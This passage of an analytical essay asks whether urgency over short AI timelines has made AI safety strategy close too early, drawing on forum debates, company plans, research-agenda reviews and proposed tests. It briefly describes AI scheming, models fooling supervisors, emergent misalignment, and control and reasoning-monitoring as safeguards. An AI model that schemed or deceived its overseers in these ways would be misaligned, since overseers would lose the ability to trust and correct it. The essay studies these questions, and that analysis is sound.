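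Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, objected that much of everyday life makes people happier for the moment or more popular with their friends without building any abilities. This is a fair criticism of the idea that people should carry on as normal, though Salamon's examples, such as learning a science or completing a difficult project with other people, were more demanding.

Buck Shlegeris made the opposite case in the comments. He suggested that some people are worth hiring if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. It might be best for them to try the longer hours and leave the field if they burn out, especially if many more people will want to do the work later. He said he was very unsure of this.

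Someone who works 60 hours a week for 18 months and then quits does as many hours of work as someone who works 35 hours a week for about two years and seven months. The first person therefore contributes more hours only if less time than that remains before the deadline.

Salamon agreed that long hours could make sense if AI safety were a single engineering project that would be over in a year or two. But there was no such project, and the field needed people who would notice when their work had stopped making sense. She had also discounted the future too steeply herself. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, after which she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still thought she mattered to it.

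Shlegeris's argument is stronger now than it was in 2022, at least for people who expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. Salamon's point about poor maps has held up better than her view of the timescale, because having less time doesn't make it any clearer which plan will work.

### Why urgent claims spread

In the comments, Salamon posted a section she had cut from the essay, about why so many causes seem urgent. She compared urgent messages to chain letters. A message that tells people to give up some leisure and bother their friends about a crisis will spread further than one that doesn't, whether or not the crisis is real. People are also worse at judging arguments when rushed, so a bad argument may survive because nobody who passes it on stops to examine it.

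She was careful to say that this doesn't make any particular emergency false. That can only be checked against the facts. But it is a reason to be wary of claims that combine an emergency with a specific demand, because a frightening message can make people feel as certain that the demand would help as they are that the emergency is real. Someone who is 60% sure that AI will soon be dangerous, and 30% sure that a particular project would help if so, should be only 18% sure that both are true.

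Salamon advised checking urgent claims in a slow, reflective state of mind at least several times a year. Someone who has to act quickly can do so and check afterwards. The check is usually worth the time. A team with a year left would use about 2% of it on a week of reflection, which could save the team from spending the rest of the year on the wrong plan.

The advice may be harder to follow than it sounds, because some people like emergencies. A later reviewer of the essay admitted to being drawn to situations where "all the moves are forced moves", because they remove uncertainty and make every trade-off easy. This resembles the need for closure, except that here the need comes first and the sense of urgency satisfies it.

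A slow, calm decision can also be wrong. Around 2016 Salamon wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought timelines were short and that she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings with every method she knew and consulted people she trusted, most of whom thought the decision was sound, both then and a few years later. She came to believe that the decision had left her with a kind of depression and difficulty caring about anything, which she found very hard to notice in herself. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common such cases are.

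### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked the essay but criticized the genre it seemed to belong to. He thought that posts against burnout often associate worrying less about extinction with pleasant words such as "healthy" and "grounded" instead of arguing for it. Readers then come away feeling they must choose between a balanced life and caring about AI risk, though nobody has given them a reason to think so.

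He also objected to treating everyday life and the arrival of AGI as separate. A parent might save for a child's education or try to stop AI from killing the child, and either way wants the child to grow up. Some readers need the opposite advice because they could do much more without breaking down.

Bensinger acknowledged that Salamon's essay was much better than most at giving specific arguments. He had read it partly as a reaction to Yudkowsky's pessimistic posts of that spring. Salamon replied that she hadn't been consciously responding to them, and that she had worried for at least five years that people in effective altruism were losing the ability to enjoy serious hobbies or an idle afternoon with friends.

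She took the complaint seriously, though. She wondered whether people had upvoted the essay as a rallying cry against burnout. She didn't want that, because a rallying cry discourages people from pointing out flaws in the reasoning. A community can seek agreement about the importance of rest as easily as about that of working all night.

Bensinger's objection applies equally to the other side. "We are in the endgame" also creates a mood, and it doesn't help a researcher judge whether another month of searching would improve her plan. It should be possible to restate both kinds of advice as plain estimates of how much time is left, how good the present plan is and how fast further searching would improve it.

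Another commenter, steven0461, made a similar request, saying that if Salamon wanted people to have broader interests, she should explain how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles would do more good than another hour of thinking about AI risk. Her essay gives reasons why such hours might help but doesn't estimate how much.

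## Whether AI safety strategy has closed too early

If AI safety researchers have stopped searching too soon, outsiders should be able to see it without knowing what anyone feels. Janis's list of defects in groupthink decisions suggests four signs to look for:

- Few options considered: researchers compare one or two strategies and never work out the others in any detail.
- Fast agreement: most people back a strategy before anyone has had time to test it.
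- Rejected options never reopened: a strategy that once looked hopeless stays off the list after circumstances change.
- No contingency plans: nobody has decided what to do if the favoured strategy fails.

A field could show all four signs and still be right to have stopped, for instance if it has a year left and a very good plan. But if a field shows none of them, it probably has not closed early, even if its members are very frightened.

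### The companies' shared plan

The AI companies come closest to fitting the critics' description. According to Wiblin, every major AI company's safety plan is to wait until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and then use it to work out how to make AI safe. He asked Ajeya Cotra whether this was reasonable in an interview published in February 2026, which also appeared as The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Cotra funded technical safety research for years at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and now works at METR. She said in the interview that the published plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give AI a growing part in safety work.

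Cotra said that she is fairly optimistic about the plan, though many people who worry about AI dismiss it. Under the plan, early AI systems would help to align and control the next generation, which would do the same for the one after. People have often used a new technology against the problems it created, as the police did with cars, which had also helped criminals.

She thinks AI will be a much harder case because there may be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that nobody can control. In that time, a company would have to move a lot of AI labour from making AI smarter to working on alignment and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. No company has committed to moving any particular fraction of that labour.

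That is a serious gap in the companies' planning. If they have twelve months, arguing about the fraction for three of them would use up a quarter of the time. Competition also gives each company a reason to keep the fraction low. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, along with the share of their code changes that AI both writes and reviews, so that outsiders could tell when the critical period was starting.

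A company that intends to build superhuman AI is unlikely to choose a plan that forbids building it. Commercial interest would therefore have ruled out many alternatives even if everyone had been calm, so the fact that three companies have the same plan does not by itself show that stress made them consider too few options.

The plan also gives researchers a reason to keep unfashionable approaches alive. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand even a very incomplete line of research to AI systems once those systems can do research. A theorist who needs fifteen years and has only two could still contribute by making her idea clear enough for an AI system to continue. If the companies mean to rely on AI systems for research, they should want those systems to have many ideas to choose from.

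### Hobbhahn's question

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, published *What's the short timeline plan?* He imagined an AI company telling him that it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if it caused a delay of no more than three months. He wanted to have a good answer, and thought the published plans fell well short of what the stakes required.

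Critics can cite the post as evidence that the field lacked an adequate plan, but that is different from choosing one too early. If researchers had chosen a strategy too early, someone should have been able to describe it to Hobbhahn.

His own answer set two minimum goals. The company has to stop anyone from stealing its model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. To catch scheming, the company would rely mainly on monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, as long as that reasoning stayed readable and honest. Its backup would be control, a set of precautions designed to get useful work from an AI even if it is trying to cause harm. If the reasoning didn't stay readable and honest, control would become the main method and monitoring the backup.

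This is a contingency plan, though Hobbhahn had a low opinion of it. He compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, and hoped the companies had something much better.

Hobbhahn narrowed the options by assuming that nobody would be willing to stop racing and that there would be no major scientific breakthroughs or international treaties. One reader found it plausible that governments wouldn't react in time, but pointed out that assuming this left out much of the work that might persuade the American government to act, or to act well. In this way, short timelines can lead people to drop an option without anyone arguing against it. Hobbhahn did list his assumptions, so readers could see what he had left out.

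### Less time for papers

People who expect AGI soon may also be less willing to write up their ideas for outsiders to check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center. He said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Hobbhahn told the same reporter that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years anywhere else.

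Researchers who skip review lose a chance to hear about options they hadn't considered. But Hilton was describing how such a person might reason, and didn't say how many people do. Most machine learning researchers have also given up on established journals because they are too slow, and there is no reason to think most of them fear extinction.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in mainstream venues. They tended to tell him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Being too busy might reflect short timelines. Wanting to talk only to colleagues is more worrying, because a researcher who thought she had thirty years could feel the same way and would be just as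 cut off from criticism.

Transformer also describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a model arrives at its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, attributed it to students needing advisors, funders needing people to fund, and free pizza. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work, so at least one large employer was willing to reconsider.

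### What insiders call mistakes

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine complained that it relied too much on theoretical argument, and eight said it was too insular. Four said that people didn't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others without realising it. Such deference could produce agreement even among researchers who aren't stressed.

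Three interviewees thought the movement had underestimated public campaigning and government policy. Holly Elmore attributed this to wishful thinking by people who enjoyed technical problems and wanted to believe that solving them was the best way to save the world. If she is right, the field neglected an option for years because its members liked their work, not because they were afraid.

McLean's numbers are minimums because he didn't raise every topic in every interview. He also asked interviewees to name mistakes, so it is unsurprising that some did. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, a LessWrong post about the same interviews, thought the interviewees were closely tied to Open Philanthropy as allies or grantees. Such a group should agree more than the field as a whole. Yet McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had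 expected, and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might realise.

The interviewees' complaints also conflict. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Four thought some public messages were too extreme, but Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over.

The field has since taken up the option Elmore thought it had neglected. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a continuing turn towards governance. 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommended career, replacing technical safety, which had held that position for four years, and MIRI had become a policy organisation. Lifland's timelines shortened sharply that same year, so at least some influential organisations reopened a rejected option while time seemed to be running out.

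### Counting research agendas

The same series of annual reviews has the fullest record of what technical researchers are trying. The third review, by Arb Research, covers December 2024 to November 2025 and lists 74 research agendas, meaning groups of papers with similar aims or methods. Counting the papers and posts under each agenda shows how the work was divided.

| Type of work | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
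|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling models' behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Tests of abilities and behaviour | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multiple AIs and differing human values | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The list shows that the field has considered more than a few options, but the first three rows contain 79% of the outputs, and much of that work studies or adjusts AI systems like today's. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that the worst problems will appear only in far more capable systems could think that those 51 agendas all depend on the same assumption, that what works on today's systems will also work on far more capable ones.

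The outputs are also spread fairly evenly. A standard way to measure this is to square each agenda's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally sized agendas that would be just as concentrated. A hundred papers split equally among ten agendas give a result of 10, but if one agenda has 91 and the others have one each, the result is about 1.2. For the 2025 review, the result is about 42.

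Counting people instead would make the field look much more concentrated. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment (adjusting a model to improve its outputs), although the two entries with that name list only 18 research outputs. The 2024 review estimated that three people were working on one mathematical theory of intelligent agents and that one was studying how the brain produces social instincts. Both agendas were still producing work a year later. Companies need models that do what customers ask, so they would employ hundreds of people on iterative alignment even if nobody feared extinction.

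The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas with 13 problems that are central to one traditional view of alignment. Of the 128 matches, 79 involve three problems: AI systems may apply their goals badly in new situations, fool their human supervisors, or learn a flawed version of human values. Only three agendas address the risk that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. The number is low partly because the review leaves out policy, where most people would look for a solution.

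The reviewers matched no agenda to the problem that a plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe might be too complex for humans to understand. This looks like a real gap, at least for companies that intend to let AI do much of the planning. But the matches are best guesses, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

The reviews are less useful for tracking changes over time, because the reviewers' methods changed. The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the number of links from 300 in 2024 to only 360 in 2025. The reviewers also split some agendas and merged others, so a change in the number of agendas might only reflect a new way of sorting them.

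Even so, the 2025 review shows how quickly researchers can gather around a new topic. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave much more widely, was a new agenda that year and already had 17 outputs. Scientists usually respond to a surprising result this way, though a critic could call it a bandwagon. Dropping other promising work to join in would be a sign of closure, but the review doesn't track what the researchers had been doing before.

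### The dispute over stopping

These reviews barely mention the field's most important disagreement. MIRI and other campaigners want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Many other researchers work inside or alongside AI companies, trying to make the systems safer as they are built. These camps disagree openly about whether anyone should build superhuman AI with present methods, so the field as a whole can't have settled on one strategy.

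Each camp could still have settled on its strategy too early. Members of a campaign group may be reluctant to question whether a halt is right in front of colleagues who have given up their careers for it, and a company's safety team may be just as reluctant to suggest one. Arguing with the other camp might even make it easier for members of each camp to agree among themselves.

Some people with very short timelines are still developing plans that need a lot of time. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a July 2026 interview in which Kokotajlo discussed "Plan A", his group's proposal to replace the AI race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. He also discussed the alternatives, including disastrous ones. According to Reed, Geoffrey Irving, whose timelines are also very short, discussed whether governments should slow AI down while researchers find out which methods they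 can trust.

Anthropic then chose to slow down a little. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

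The delay is half as long as the three months Hobbhahn's imaginary company would have accepted. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

The announcement is evidence against the idea that urgency makes organisations stop reconsidering their strategy, though supporters of a halt could reasonably call it a gesture. It came less than three weeks after Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts, and it included a waiting period, which a panicking organisation would be unlikely to adopt.

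Kokotajlo and Erdil talked on Patel's podcast three days before the announcement. They took the near future about equally seriously despite their very different forecasts, which suggests that a shared sense of urgency doesn't always come from short timelines.

### A test using changing forecasts

AI timeline forecasts lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in 2026, which allows a rough test of whether urgency narrows strategy. If it does, the range of approaches researchers tried should have widened in 2025 and narrowed in 2026.

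Dropping slow projects when time is short may just be sensible planning. Variety among fast projects is a better sign of whether strategy has closed too early, because a shorter deadline gives much less reason to stop comparing approaches that would all be ready in time.

| Possible cause | As forecasts lengthen | As forecasts shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible planning | Slow projects return | Slow projects disappear, but fast ones stay varied |
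| Urgency that cuts the search short | Variety grows among fast and slow projects | Variety shrinks even among fast projects |
| Freezing on an early choice | Little changes | Little changes |
| Preferences of funders or employers | Variety changes only if their preferences do | Variety changes only if their preferences do |

A funder could run the test on its own records. Someone who didn't know the dates of the grant applications would label each one as fast or slow and record its approach. The funder could then calculate how evenly the fast applications were spread among approaches in each quarter since the start of 2025, using the formula that gives 42 for the 2025 review. Applications are better than grants because they show what researchers wanted to do before the funder chose among them. They are still imperfect, since people tend to propose work they expect to be funded.

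No public record of grants, research agendas or job moves seems to cover both changes in the forecasts in consistent categories. The 2024 review gave public funding figures for many agendas, but Arb Research no longer collects them. The 2025 review covers a year in which timelines first shortened and then lengthened, but it doesn't separate the two phases. Its coverage also ended almost a year before the large revision of November 2026.

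The evidence is limited and mixed. When Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025, many forecasters had lengthened their timelines, but the major companies still had the same plan. OpenAI had been preparing to align an automated alignment researcher since at least 2024. Keeping the plan as timelines lengthened fits freezing or commercial interest better than urgency. In January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was later than at any other point in the past two years, Forethought published its doubts about concentrating on short timelines. This fits the idea that people consider more options when they think they have time, though it is only one research note.

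Plan A and Anthropic's delay are evidence that strategy has not closed too early, because both appeared after forecasts had begun to shorten. Some people in the field also complain that strategy changes too much. In *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum discussion from April 2025, one participant criticised people who change their strategy whenever a new model comes out, and recommended campaigning for a pause, arguing that it makes sense on almost any timeline. Another agreed that people plan too much around a single median year and should consider the whole range of possible dates.

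### Other reasons for agreement

Even if the test found that strategy had narrowed, stress would be only one of several possible explanations, and ruling out each of the others would require different evidence.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the agreement among safety researchers is that people who already agree are more likely to join the field. The MATS training programme now gets about twenty times as many applications as it did three years earlier and is almost as hard to get into as Harvard, so it could fill every place with people who think like its mentors. MATS could ask applicants which strategy they favour, then ask them again a year later. If they already agree on the first day, stress in the field can't be the reason. If they start with varied views and converge, stress could plausibly be why, especially if the most anxious people converge the most. Rejected applicants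 would be a useful comparison because they might also converge, just from reading the same news.

Selection can also affect how people interpret what they find. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about studies of scheming in AI systems because most come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community. They think people worried about AI may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour, and they warn of "groupthink". But someone working alone could make the same mistake, and the remedy would be stricter experiments rather than less stressful meetings.

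People may also agree because the evidence is good. To test this, someone could give the same evidence to experts who have no career in AI safety and no particular fear of AI, and ask them to rank the main strategies. If their ranking matched the field's, stress would not be needed to explain the agreement. The outsiders would need enough time to learn the subject, since they might otherwise disagree out of ignorance. Even then, the test would work better for technical questions, such as whether a certain kind of monitoring catches scheming, than for the choice between a halt and safer development, which also depends on what people think governments will do.

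Funding is harder to separate from stress because both can make people drop an idea. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. A researcher who wants to be paid has reason to propose what it likes. She would probably know she was doing this, whereas Janis's theory predicts that under stress she would come to believe in the favoured plan. An anonymous survey could ask researchers what they would work on if they didn't have to consider funding. If many of them named something other than their current project, funding would be the better explanation. Another test would be whether researchers changed projects when a funder changed its priorities but forecasts stayed the same.

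Employers can narrow research in a similar way. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for unflattering implications. Researchers learned to avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish. If such restrictions are what narrows research, people who leave a company should take up the neglected topics soon afterwards, even if they are as worried about AI as ever. People who leave may have disagreed with their employer more than those who stay, so a useful comparison would be researchers at non-profits who have similar timelines.

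Comparing members of a single safety team could isolate the effect of stress more directly, because they share an employer, a source of funding and access to the same internal evidence. Each member could privately list the alternatives to the team's plan that they had seriously considered in the past six months, and rate how rushed and anxious they had felt. If the most rushed and anxious members listed the fewest alternatives, their employer and funding couldn't explain the difference, though whoever ran the study would have to check that those members hadn't simply been given more work.
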